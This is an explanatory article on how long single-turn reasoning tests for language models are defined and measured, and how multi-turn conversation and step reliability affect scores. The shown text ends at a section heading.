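# Testing long single-turn reasoning in language models

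## What a long single-turn reasoning test is

In a long single-turn reasoning test, a language model receives a whole problem in one message and must answer it in one response, and the answer depends on a long series of connected steps. Some tests chain mathematics problems so that each needs the answer to the one before. Others ask for a running total over a long list of values. All of them are difficult at least partly because of their length, since a model that can do each step may still fail to do all of them in a row.

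### Basic terms

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A turn is one message to the model and the model's one response, including any reasoning before the answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses "turn" in much the same way, for a single interaction that may contain many steps, and measures a task's length by its number of steps.

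The context window is all the text a model can draw on while it writes, including its own response. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares it to working memory. Anthropic's recent models have a window of a million tokens, and a single response can be up to 128,000 tokens long.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes short chains from long ones. A short chain goes through a few steps in order without revisiting any, while a long chain has many more steps, tries several paths, and returns to earlier steps to check and revise them. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, they usually write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of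 tokens of reasoning per problem.

The token budget is the maximum number of tokens a model may write in one response. Reasoning counts against it, and OpenAI warns in its guide that a model can use up the budget before it writes any visible answer. An empty response on a long test may therefore mean only that the evaluator set the budget too low.

Finally, a benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets people compare one model with another.

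### Three conditions

With these terms, three conditions define the test:

1. Full information. The prompt contains every fact the task needs. The model may use general knowledge from its training, such as how to multiply, but nobody hands it anything further once it has started.
2. Single response. The model answers once, and nothing outside the model comments on its work before it finishes.
3. Dependence. The answer needs many steps, and later steps need the results of earlier ones.

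The single-response condition rules out only outside feedback. Chen and colleagues also count a model's review of its own earlier conclusions as feedback, and a model taking one of these tests can do this as much as its budget allows.

The dependence condition is the loosest of the three. No agreed number of steps makes a test long, and steps can depend on each other to different degrees. In Sinha and colleagues' task, the model reads a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, then a list of words, and must look up each word's number and add it to a total. The best model of 2025 completed more than two thousand of these steps in one turn. But the numbers can be added in any order, so the task is parallelizable in theory, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. A model could total separate parts of the list and then combine them. It couldn't do this with a chain of problems in which each one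 needs the previous answer.

### A small example

Suppose that the prompt reads as follows.

> Problem 1. A shop has 14 boxes with 6 pencils in each. How many pencils does it have?
>
> Problem 2. Let A be the answer to Problem 1. A school buys A pencils and hands out 29. How many remain?
>
> Problem 3. Let B be the answer to Problem 2. The school sells the B pencils for 3 cents each. How many cents does it take in?
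>
> Give all three answers.

The model reads all three problems at once, but the prompt doesn't give the values of A and B, so the model has to work them out. It calculates 14 × 6 = 84 in Problem 1, uses 84 in Problem 2 to get 84 − 29 = 55, and uses 55 in Problem 3 to get 55 × 3 = 165. The grader compares 84, 55 and 165 with an answer key and ignores the working.

*R-HORIZON* (2025), a benchmark that links existing problems in a similar way, uses all-or-nothing scoring, so a response with any wrong answer earns no credit. If the model writes 14 × 6 = 74 instead of 84, it will then get 45 and 135, and all three answers will be wrong even though the later subtraction and multiplication are correct. If the prompt gave 84 and 55 in place of A and B, the same mistake would make only the first answer wrong.

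Three problems are too few to make a test long. The longest mathematics chains in *R-HORIZON* contain sixteen problems, each of which takes several steps to solve.

### Tests that look similar

Long-document tests also fill the context window, but with input. The model reads a book or a pile of records and answers a question that may take only a step or two. Sinha and colleagues distinguish work on long contexts, which studies performance as the input grows, from their own work, which studies performance as the output grows. The pencil prompt is only a few lines long, and the prompt for a much harder chain could be hardly any longer. The two abilities overlap in practice because a model must read everything it has already written. Accuracy and recall decline as tokens accumulate, according to Anthropic's documentation, so a weakness with long contexts can look like a failure of reasoning.

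Long-form writing tests require a long output whose parts depend little on each other. An example is Longform Creative Writing, one of the writing benchmarks that *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) draws on. A story needs some consistency, since a character who dies in chapter two should not turn up in chapter five, but a dull second chapter does not make the fifth one wrong. These tests also have no answer key.

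An ordinary exam question meets the conditions of full information and single response but has too few steps. The boundary is blurred, because a hard competition problem can take a reasoning model tens of thousands of tokens. However, an exam writer cannot double the number of steps in a question while keeping each step equally hard, which is easy to do with a chain or a running sum.

Agent tests have plenty of dependent steps but don't meet the other two conditions. An agent is a model that acts through tools, observes the result, and acts again. *UltraHorizon* (2025), an agent benchmark, counts each interaction between the agent and its environment as a step. The agent has to explore to find out what it needs to know, and it learns something new from every interaction.

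Some prompts join several unrelated problems. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) reports a test that uses this design to simulate long reasoning. The output is long and the model answers once, but no problem depends on another's answer, so the prompt doesn't meet the dependence condition.

### Hard cases

A model may stop partway through its reasoning, run a calculation in Python, read the result and carry on. The user sees one response, but Anthropic's documentation treats the returned result as the start of a new turn. That reading is better for testing, because the model has just received information from outside itself. A tool call therefore fits poorly with the single-response condition. A web search also fits poorly with the full-information condition, and a calculator does steps that the evaluator may have wanted the model to do.

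Tools and the software around a model can change its score greatly. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of the items in GDP.pdf, a set of 100 prompts built on real PDF documents. The figure rose to 72.7% in an internal harness (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work) and to 87.6% with Python tools. GDP.pdf is not a test of long chains, but a reader who saw only one of these scores would not know which setup produced it.

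Compaction, in which a system replaces a model's earlier text with a summary when the context grows too large, is harder to classify. Anthropic's documentation page *Compaction* lists the steps: the service detects that the input has passed a threshold, generates a summary, stores it, and continues the response from the shortened context. OpenAI also offers compaction partway through a response, and its summary is an encrypted item that people cannot read. Compaction adds no new facts, so the full-information condition holds. But the text before the summary and the text after it come from different contexts, so one could fairly count them as two responses linked by the summary.

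Whether a model that summarizes its reasoning partway through still gives a single response depends largely on who writes the summaries. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write a short summary after each block of reasoning and then hid the block, all within one uninterrupted run. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% this way, against 75.2% without the summaries. It seems reasonable to count this as one response, because the model does all the work itself.

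*Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (Cao and Xie, 2026) tests a small reasoning model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on a prompt of 64 unrelated multiplications. When the model worked without interruption, it got 46.9% of them right, and almost none of the last few. In the other runs, the system cut the reasoning every 2,048 tokens and had the model continue from a short state, either a summary written by a separate trained model or a copy of the last 256 tokens. The model scored 82.2% with the summaries and 74.0% with the copied tokens, so most of the gain came from shortening the context.

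The model that did the multiplying had not changed, so this large improvement should be credited to the system of two models. The problems were also unrelated, so forgetting earlier ones did little harm. In a linked chain, a summary that left out one needed answer could make all the later answers wrong.

Evaluators can enable compaction themselves. *Compaction*, a page in the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, shows how to add it to an agent in one line of code. Published scores sometimes combine compaction with other changes. *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page summarising results on the exam of that name, gives Claude Mythos Preview 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, code execution and compaction every 50,000 tokens. Those two figures don't show how much of the difference came from compaction. Long-test scores should be reported with the compaction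 setting.

Voting over many parallel attempts also strains the single-response condition, because the system generates several responses to produce one answer. Chen and colleagues describe work in which at least one attempt was correct given enough trials, but a scoring rule that accepted any correct attempt would clearly measure something other than single-response reasoning. A vote is stricter, but it doesn't lengthen the chain that any one attempt can complete. In preliminary tests by Sinha and colleagues, majority voting only marginally increased the number of steps that models could carry out in a turn. The single-response condition is hard to enforce with commercial products that may combine attempts internally. OpenAI's pro mode does more work on each request and returns a single final answer, with the tokens for all of that work added together, so an evaluator who uses it cannot assume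 that one chain of thought produced the answer.

The last case is a short answer after long hidden reasoning. A model might think for 40,000 tokens and then print one number. This satisfies the single-response condition, because the reasoning is part of the response even when it is hidden. The dependence condition is harder to check. OpenAI tells users how many reasoning tokens its models used but does not show them the tokens, and an evaluator cannot tell from the count whether the model worked through the steps in order. It may have found a shortcut or remembered the answer. The evaluator has to build the problem so that neither is likely to work, for instance by generating new numbers for each test and asking for the intermediate answers too.

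### Why evaluators want such tests

One reason to use long tests is that models are nearing the top scores on short benchmarks. Claude Fable 5 scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, according to Thezvi, and Anthropic considers that set of graduate-level science questions saturated. Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models and those models are close to the highest level observed on it. The paper examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29.

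This reason is weaker than it looks. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news if the benchmark was valid and models have mastered the task. A longer test is also not the only remedy. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs of eight agent benchmarks and traced much of the saturation to pass/fail grading, which discards differences that a graded score would keep. Hu's evidence concerns agents, but all-or-nothing scoring of a chain of problems is also pass/fail grading and may well hide differences too.

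Success on isolated questions does not show that a model can reason reliably over a long chain, which requires consistency at every step. Even on easy questions, a model can score high and still be quite unreliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find simple. The best five got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when credit required consistent success across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

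Results on chains of problems support this, at least for the models of 2025. In *R-HORIZON*, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.3% on single problems from the 2025 AIME and 24.6% on chains of five. Some of that drop is expected, because five problems give a model five chances to go wrong. But predicting the second score from the first requires assuming that the model is as reliable on the fifth problem as on the first.

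## How conversation changes the measurement

A user can also present a long reasoning problem in pieces, over several turns. The user states a goal, the model answers, the user adds a fact or objects, and the model tries again. The score then depends on both how well the model reasons and how well it handles the conversation, and the two are hard to separate afterwards.

### What a conversation adds

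Suppose a user gives a model the pencil problem over several messages. The first message asks only how much money the school will take in. The second says that the pencils sell for 3 cents each. Later messages mention the 14 boxes, the 6 pencils in each box and the 29 pencils that the school hands out. The arithmetic is the same, but the model now also has to combine information from separate messages.

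In a conversation, some of the information arrives late, so a model that answers after the second message has to invent the number of pencils, and it may keep using that number after the real one arrives. Late information can also help if it divides the work into parts that the model can finish one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models translate ten-sentence German documents, either all at once or with two new sentences in each turn. Neither model did worse in the conversation, and GPT-4o's score rose from 35.9 to 40.9 on a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation.

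The model also has to work out what the user wants. A vague first message can be read in several ways, and a wrong guess lowers the score, but in conversation the model can ask for clarification. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) tested the same models on arithmetic problems with missing facts, which they requested either in a single turn or over several. On the more complex problems, two Qwen3 reasoning models were less accurate over several turns, while GPT-5-mini's accuracy stayed stable.

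Feedback usually raises a score, because a model that is told its answer is wrong can try again. But some models use feedback poorly. *WILT* (Banatt, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a "doom loop", in which a model gives an unsatisfactory answer and then keeps sending nearly the same message. If the user instead adds a new fact without commenting on the last answer, the model may mistake this for approval.

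Finally, the model's own earlier answers stay in its context, where they can serve as notes. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a dialogue benchmark, keeping these answers helped models keep track of constraints that are easy to overlook. But in another of its tasks, removing them and leaving only the user's messages reduced the errors that models had introduced themselves. Scale AI reports from its MultiChallenge benchmark that editing their own earlier responses seems harder for models than recalling information or following instructions.

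Because these effects work in both directions, comparing early turns with late ones doesn't reveal much. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of dialogues with tool use, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. *ToolTurns* warns that this gap does not isolate how much depending on earlier dialogue lowers scores, since the model that graded the answers did not see the tool results from earlier requests. The follow-ups were also different tasks from the openings. A cleaner comparison gives a model the same task as a single request and as a conversation.

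### The same task in one turn and in several

Laban and colleagues made this comparison with 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, splitting each into pieces they call shards. One original instruction is to work out how long a boy needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. (He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours.) In the split version, the first shard is only the question of how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight. The other four add that his opponent is his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

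A language model proposed how to split each instruction and reworded the pieces so that those after the first made sense in any order. Laban and colleagues then joined the pieces into one prompt, once in order and once shuffled, and discarded the instruction if models scored less than 80% of their original result on either version. People reviewed the remaining instructions.

The main experiment presented each instruction in three ways:

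- Full prompt. The model gets the original instruction in one message.
- Joined prompt. The model gets all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list.
- Conversation. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It knows all the pieces and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that fits best and rewording it lightly. The exchange ends when the tested model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal.

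Nobody tells the tested model that the first message is incomplete. As a control, the split pieces are also joined into a single prompt. If the splitting had lost information or made the wording confusing, scores on the joined prompt would fall too, so any further drop in the conversation must come from the conversation itself.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving elementary maths problems, captioning tables, and summarizing about twenty documents. The first four tasks have right-or-wrong answers, and the other two get a graded score. They ran each model ten times on each instruction in each form, for a total of more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

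All 15 models did worse in conversation, with an average drop of 39%. On the joined prompt they kept 95.1% of their full-prompt score, so rewording explains only a small part of the loss. The loss varied a lot between tasks. The models' average score fell from 88% to 36% on database queries, but only from 72% to 51% on Python functions.

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) point out in the published version of the paper that the scoring favoured the conversation, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt, while in a single turn it had one attempt. They also describe the experiment as a stress test, because real users seldom reveal exactly one fact at a time. A smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggests that revealing one fact at a time doesn't matter much, since both models became far less consistent even when the instruction came in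 two pieces. But that experiment used only instructions that could be cut into eight pieces, which are harder than most, and the models might stay consistent on simpler instructions split in two.

The 39% is a relative loss, meaning that models kept 61% of their single-turn score on average. The caption of the first figure in the 2025 preprint gives 35% without explanation. The published version's caption gives 39%, and the full table of results supports that number, so the 35% looks like a mistake that the researchers later corrected. It may have come from counting percentage points, since the average score on the four right-or-wrong tasks fell by about 35 points, from 84% to 49%.

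These models were from 2024 and early 2025. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, although some models lost just 10% to 20% on the Python tasks.

Other kinds of questions show a smaller effect. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) used the same three forms for questions that require combining several facts, such as where a certain film's director was born. In conversation, ten models, most of them small, lost 17% of their score when they answered from memory and 11.7% when a search system supplied documents based on everything the user had said so far. One likely reason for the smaller losses is that these questions have short factual answers. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses when a model must produce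 something longer, such as a program, and each new piece of information changes the whole solution.

### Lower ability or lower consistency

An average score can fall because a model can no longer solve some problems, or because it solves them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate these with two measures, which they calculate from the ten runs of each instruction and then average:

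- aptitude = the 90th-percentile score
- unreliability = the 90th-percentile score − the 10th-percentile score

The paper illustrates the difference with an imaginary model and ten problems. Given full prompts, the model always solves nine of the problems and never solves the tenth, so its average and aptitude are both 90% and its unreliability is zero. In conversation, its average falls to 60%. If it now always solves six problems and never solves the other four, its aptitude has also fallen to 60% and its unreliability is still zero. If it instead solves each of the same nine problems in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90%, but its unreliability has risen to 90%.

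The real models came closer to the second case. Their aptitude fell by 16% on average, while their unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, a good run and a bad run on the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

Aptitude is a generous measure on right-or-wrong tasks, because two successes in ten runs are enough to give an instruction the full 100. A model that used to solve a problem every time and now solves it twice in ten runs has lost no aptitude by this definition, though most people would say it had become worse at the problem. The finding therefore shows that models in conversation could often still reach the right answer, but not that their ability was intact.

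Laban and colleagues found that, on the code and maths tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth, but this is only a correlation. Better evidence comes from a variant in which the user ends the conversation by saying that the earlier answers were wrong, repeating every piece in one list and asking the model to try again. The last message then contains everything in the joined prompt. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% in the ordinary conversation, 76.6% with the repetition and 90.9% on the joined prompt. So the earlier exchange still lowered its score by about 14 points when no information was missing or out of date.

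The most likely cause of the lower scores in conversation is the model's own earlier answers. Correct programs from conversations were 27% longer than correct programs from full prompts, which is consistent with models adding to a poor first attempt instead of starting again. More reasoning did not help either, since the two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. In the published version, Laban and colleagues add that telling models in advance that the user might reveal the request over several turns raised scores by only about 1%.

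### The dispute over the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models in these conversations can still do the tasks but misjudge what the user means. They express this with a formula for the probability that a model gives response R after conversation C, where I stands for each thing the user might want:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C)

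P(R | I) describes how the model carries out a request it has understood, and P(I | C) describes how it infers the request from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that execution stays about the same in conversation but inference gets worse, because a model that lacks details assumes the user wants what an average user would want. They consider early guessing a rational result of training that rewards helpful answers, and they conclude that larger models or better training can't close the gap alone.

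Liu and colleagues' remedy puts a second model, the Mediator, between the user and the model under test. The Mediator rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request, and the tested model sees only this request. Another component writes a short list of rules for the Mediator by comparing failed conversations with the matching full prompts, using five instructions per task. One rule is that a user who has not explicitly approved an answer is not satisfied with it. Liu and colleagues tested three models on the four right-or-wrong tasks and had the user reveal the pieces in a logical order.

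| Model | Full prompt | Conversation | Conversation with Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The Mediator recovered somewhat more than half of the loss for each model. A memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, so forgetting was probably not the main problem.

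These results fit the claim that the models could do the tasks, but Liu and colleagues also claim that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. The second claim doesn't fit the benchmark very well, because the user has revealed every piece of the instruction by the last turn, and models do almost as well when those pieces are joined in one prompt as they do on the original instruction. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether the user has accepted the earlier answers. The Mediator also hides those answers from the tested model, so some of its benefit may come from the cleaner context. Removing the old answers without rewriting anything would help distinguish these explanations.

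Liu and colleagues also say that models of all sizes lose a constant 60% or so in the original experiment. The loss was 39%, and 60% is about the share of the score that models kept.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, tried to remove the gap by training five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, each model learned from example conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing fact, and answers only when it has everything. In the second stage, the original model acted as a teacher and received all the pieces in one prompt, while the model in training, the student, received them over a conversation that included its own replies. Training then moved the student's probability for each token of the final answer closer to the teacher's. No stronger model wrote the final answers, so any improvement in the maths had to come from what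 the model could already do in a single turn.

On elementary maths problems in conversation, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their original joined-prompt scores. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7% in conversation, compared with 71.5% on the joined prompt before training. The first stage of training, which taught it to wait, produced only part of this gain, raising its score to 55.6%. The smallest model's joined-prompt score fell from 60.2% to 52.6% after training.

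Chen, Wu and Leskovec conclude that the gap comes from behaviour and not from a lack of capability. Their success counts against the view that better training can't close it. However, they trained and tested their models on the same kind of simulated user, who always supplies the missing facts eventually and never changes their mind. The models may partly have learned this user's habits, which is close to what Liu and colleagues recommend. The maths was also easy and the models were small, so it isn't clear that the method would help a frontier model as much on hard problems.

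Still, both groups agree that a model can fail in conversation at a problem it can solve when it has all the facts at once. A low score in conversation is therefore weak evidence of poor reasoning.

### The case for testing over several turns

Banatt and colleagues argue against relying on fixed questions that a model answers at once, which make up most reasoning benchmarks. Copies of those questions may be in the model's training data, so a correct answer might come from memory. They also point out that real work often requires a person to gather evidence before reasoning about it, as in finding a fault in a program, and a test that supplies all the evidence doesn't test this.

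The WILT benchmark adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Every item starts with the same prompt to find a hidden rule about three numbers. If the rule is x < y < z, for instance, the model might propose 2, 4, 6 and learn that these numbers fit. It can propose up to 30 sets of numbers, one per turn, and then has one chance to state the rule. A good player looks for cases that would prove its guess wrong, but many models proposed more cases that fitted their current guess, a mistake people also often make.

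The models were from 2024, and their scores were low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, finding 14 of 50 rules (28%). OpenAI's reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview found 13 and 12, but differences this small on 50 items don't establish a ranking.

In a follow-up experiment, Banatt and colleagues took the test cases and results that one model had collected, gave them to another model in a single prompt, and asked for the rule. With the cases that chatgpt-4o-latest had collected, o1-mini found 19 rules, more than any model had found in the full test. It was evidently better at inferring a rule from good evidence than at collecting the evidence. The single-turn test separated these two abilities, which o1-mini's original score of 13 had combined.

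The argument about memory is weaker than the argument about evidence. Memory is a problem for any test that reuses public questions, however many turns it has, and new problems avoid it even in a single turn. But no single-turn test can show whether a model knows what evidence to look for, because the evaluator has already found it. Some benchmarks have moved towards interaction, including Starburst, a set of discovery problems that began as single prompts, and ARC-AGI-3, whose predecessors used static puzzles.

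A single-turn test also doesn't measure how well a model recovers from errors that somebody else points out. Schweim and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, had ten models extend and reorganize a growing Python program over a chain of steps. Automatic tests checked the code after each step, and a model that failed got one chance to correct it. The number of steps a model completed was only partly correlated with how often it recovered from a failure. GPT-5 was best at both, but some smaller models recovered well without getting very far along the chain. So a single-turn score for depth is a poor guide to how a model will respond to a failed test.

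### What remains in a single turn

In a single-turn test, the user adds no information after the initial prompt. The format also removes most of the ambiguity about what the user wants, if the evaluator has written a clear and complete prompt.

A single-turn test still requires the model to read the instructions. Laban and colleagues joined the pieces of a split-up prompt into one message that carried the same facts as the full prompt, and models still lost about 5% of their score on average. OLMo 2 13B, one of the weakest models, lost 13.5%. Part of the score on any long prompt therefore reflects how easily the model copes with the prompt's wording.

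Format also affects a single-turn score. On the tool-calling task, Chen, Wu and Leskovec found that Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, scored 74.5% on the full prompt before training and 89.0% in conversation afterwards. The conversation gave the same facts in a less convenient form, so the model should hardly have done better there. They attribute the difference to the checker, which required an exact format and rejected some calls with the right meaning until the model learned the format from a few dozen examples. A long chain that ends in a list of answers may also have correct answers marked wrong because of their format, especially under all-or-nothing scoring.

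The model's own errors also stay in the conversation. One wrong number can make every later answer wrong, as in the pencil problem, and earlier mistakes can make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Models were fairly consistent in the single-turn runs of Laban and colleagues, but those tasks were short. The researchers capped responses at 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 for reasoning models, and some long single-turn tests need several times as many. These runs therefore can't show whether a model stays consistent over a response that long.

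## Step reliability and the length a model can sustain

A short formula relates a model's accuracy on single steps to the length of the chain it can finish. Real models break its assumptions in several ways, but it provides a baseline for their scores.

### From step accuracy to length

Suppose a model has the same probability p of doing each step correctly, regardless of how earlier steps turned out, and never repairs a mistake. It then gets all t steps right with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, it gets ten steps right 90% of the time and a hundred steps right only 37% of the time.

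The horizon length H is the number of steps at which success falls to some level s. Setting p^t = s and taking logarithms of both sides gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula and use s = 0.5 unless they state otherwise. The table gives horizons to the nearest whole step.

| Step accuracy | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 |
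| 0.95 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost exactly −(1 − p), so the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point, but it makes errors ten times rarer and the horizon about ten times longer. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.59 adds nine points but extends the horizon only from 1 step to about 1.3.

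This is why Sinha and colleagues think short benchmarks can give a false impression of slowing progress. A model has to raise its step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.71 to double its horizon from 1 step to 2, but only from 0.958 to 0.979 to double it from 16 steps to 32. A model could therefore keep doubling its horizon while its score on single steps hardly changed.

The same sensitivity makes it hard to predict a long horizon from a short test. If 1% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, the benchmark can't distinguish a model with 99.9% accuracy from a perfect one, even though the formula gives a horizon of 693 steps for the first and no limit for the second.

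### Problems of unequal difficulty

The problems in a chain are rarely equally hard. If the model solves them separately with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected success rate on the whole chain is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. For linked problems, the evaluator has to measure each probability with the correct earlier answers filled in.

Using the average success rate instead of multiplying the rates for each problem gives too high a prediction of how often a model will solve them all. If a model solves nine problems 99% of the time each and a tenth 50% of the time, multiplying the ten rates predicts that it will solve all ten 46% of the time. The average rate is 94.1%, and raising that to the tenth power gives 54%.

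A score below the product means the model did worse on the problems together than separately. It may have run out of tokens or lost track of an earlier result, or its accuracy may have declined as the response grew. Linking the problems can also add work that the separate tests didn't include. Researchers have measured large shortfalls on linked problems, but comparing the score with the product doesn't show which of these causes is responsible.

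A score above the product can mean that the model corrected some of its mistakes. A later problem sometimes exposes an earlier error, for example when a count of pencils comes out as a fraction. Working through earlier problems may also help the model solve later ones.

But even without any of this, a score can exceed the product if successes cluster in the same chains. On a test of five-problem chains, for example, a model might solve every problem in half the chains and none in the other half. Its average accuracy on single problems would be 50%, so the product would predict that it completes 0.5^5, or about 3%, of the chains, but it would complete 50%. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by calculating the product for each chain separately and then averaging the results.

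### Right once and right every time

Repeated tries at easy questions show how much clustering matters. Kelly and colleagues built Humanity's First Exam from 544 prompts in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, each time in a single turn and without tools.

The strictest score takes four of the six runs on each of the four prompts and gives credit only if all sixteen answers are right. This result is averaged over every way of choosing the runs. An occasional error lowers this score much more than it lowers ordinary accuracy. If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six runs, its ordinary accuracy on that prompt is 83%, but only a third of the possible sets of four runs contain no wrong answer.

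Google's Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 95.6% on a single try. If its tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, it would get sixteen in a row right 49% of the time. It actually did so 80.5% of the time, because its failures were concentrated on certain prompts. Failures were even more concentrated for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest score. It got 97.8% right on a single try and 97.5% right four times in a row, so nearly all its failures came from a few prompts that it failed repeatedly. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it failed only some of the time.

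Independence holds much better between different prompts in a family. Kelly and colleagues estimated how each model would score on a whole family if its four prompts were independent, by raising the model's score for four right answers on one prompt to the fourth power. For Gemini 4 Carbon this gives 77.4%, close to the actual 80.5%. The twelve best models beat this estimate by only 1.9 to 7.8 points, so a model's failure on one prompt was weak evidence that it would fail the others in the family.

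These figures don't give the error rate on easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed. Most of the wrong answers also came from misreading images. On the mathematical and rule-following families, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the strictest measure. The sixteen answers came from separate responses, so a mistake in one could not affect another the way it can within a long chain.

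### When step accuracy changes

Within one response, the independence assumption matters less than it seems to. The probability of a faultless run of t steps is the probability that step 1 is right, times the probability that step 2 is right given that step 1 was, and so on. If each of these conditional probabilities equals p, the product is exactly p^t, however badly the model would behave after a mistake. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a run with an unrepaired mistake has already failed, so further mistakes don't change its score.

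Self-conditioning, the tendency of earlier mistakes to cause new ones, affects the prediction mainly through how an evaluator measures p. Sinha and colleagues' step accuracy counts whether a model updated its total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. Runs that already contain mistakes lower this average, so p^t calculated from it would underestimate the share of runs with no mistakes. Self-conditioning can still cause new mistakes after a model corrects an earlier one, because the earlier mistake stays in the context.

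The assumption of constant accuracy matters more. In Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment, accuracy was lower at the hundredth turn than at the start even when the researchers replaced the model's history with a fully correct one, so the decline comes from length itself.

Even a slow decline in step reliability can greatly shorten the horizon. Suppose a model's error rate is 0.01% on the first step and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each later step. Extrapolating from the first step alone would give a 50% horizon of almost 7,000 steps, but the actual horizon would be about 117.

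### Mistakes that a model repairs

Sinha and colleagues note that their assumptions resemble those of a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied the formula to tokens. If each token has probability e of taking the response outside the set of correct answers, and nothing brings it back, a response of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This probability falls exponentially with length, and LeCun concluded that models that write one token after another have a flaw that only a major redesign could fix.

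The algebra is right, but the prediction depends on the size of e. With one fatal error per thousand tokens, a response of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 tries. Gemini 4 Neon wrote about 9,900 reasoning tokens per question on Humanity's First Exam and answered 96.8% correctly. By LeCun's formula, that accuracy implies roughly three fatal errors per million tokens. The model probably writes wrong or unhelpful tokens more often than that, but most of them probably do no lasting damage, because there are many acceptable ways to continue and the model can go back and check.

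More reasoning also made some models more reliable, which is hard to explain if each extra token is just another chance to fail. On the mathematical and rule-following families, Gemini 4 Carbon's strictest score rose from 55.1% at low reasoning effort to 97.5% at high effort. The benefit varied widely by model, and Gemini 4 Neon's overall score barely changed between low effort and its highest setting.

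The formula can account for corrections. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and corrects 90% of those mistakes, only 0.1% of steps end in a lasting error, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. But if checking also leads the model to wrongly change one correct step in a thousand, the lasting error rate roughly doubles and the horizon falls back to about 350. For a model that is already very accurate, avoiding these wrong changes matters as much as finding mistakes.

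A model can work out the right result and still give the wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 cases in which a model made an error in a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model reached the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer. Nearly all of the 132 cases came from small models.

One could defend LeCun's argument by defining e to include only mistakes that a model never repairs. The probability of success would still fall exponentially with length if e were constant. But e could be small enough to allow very long responses, and training could make it smaller, so the argument would no longer show that the approach is doomed.

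### Accuracy at increasing depths

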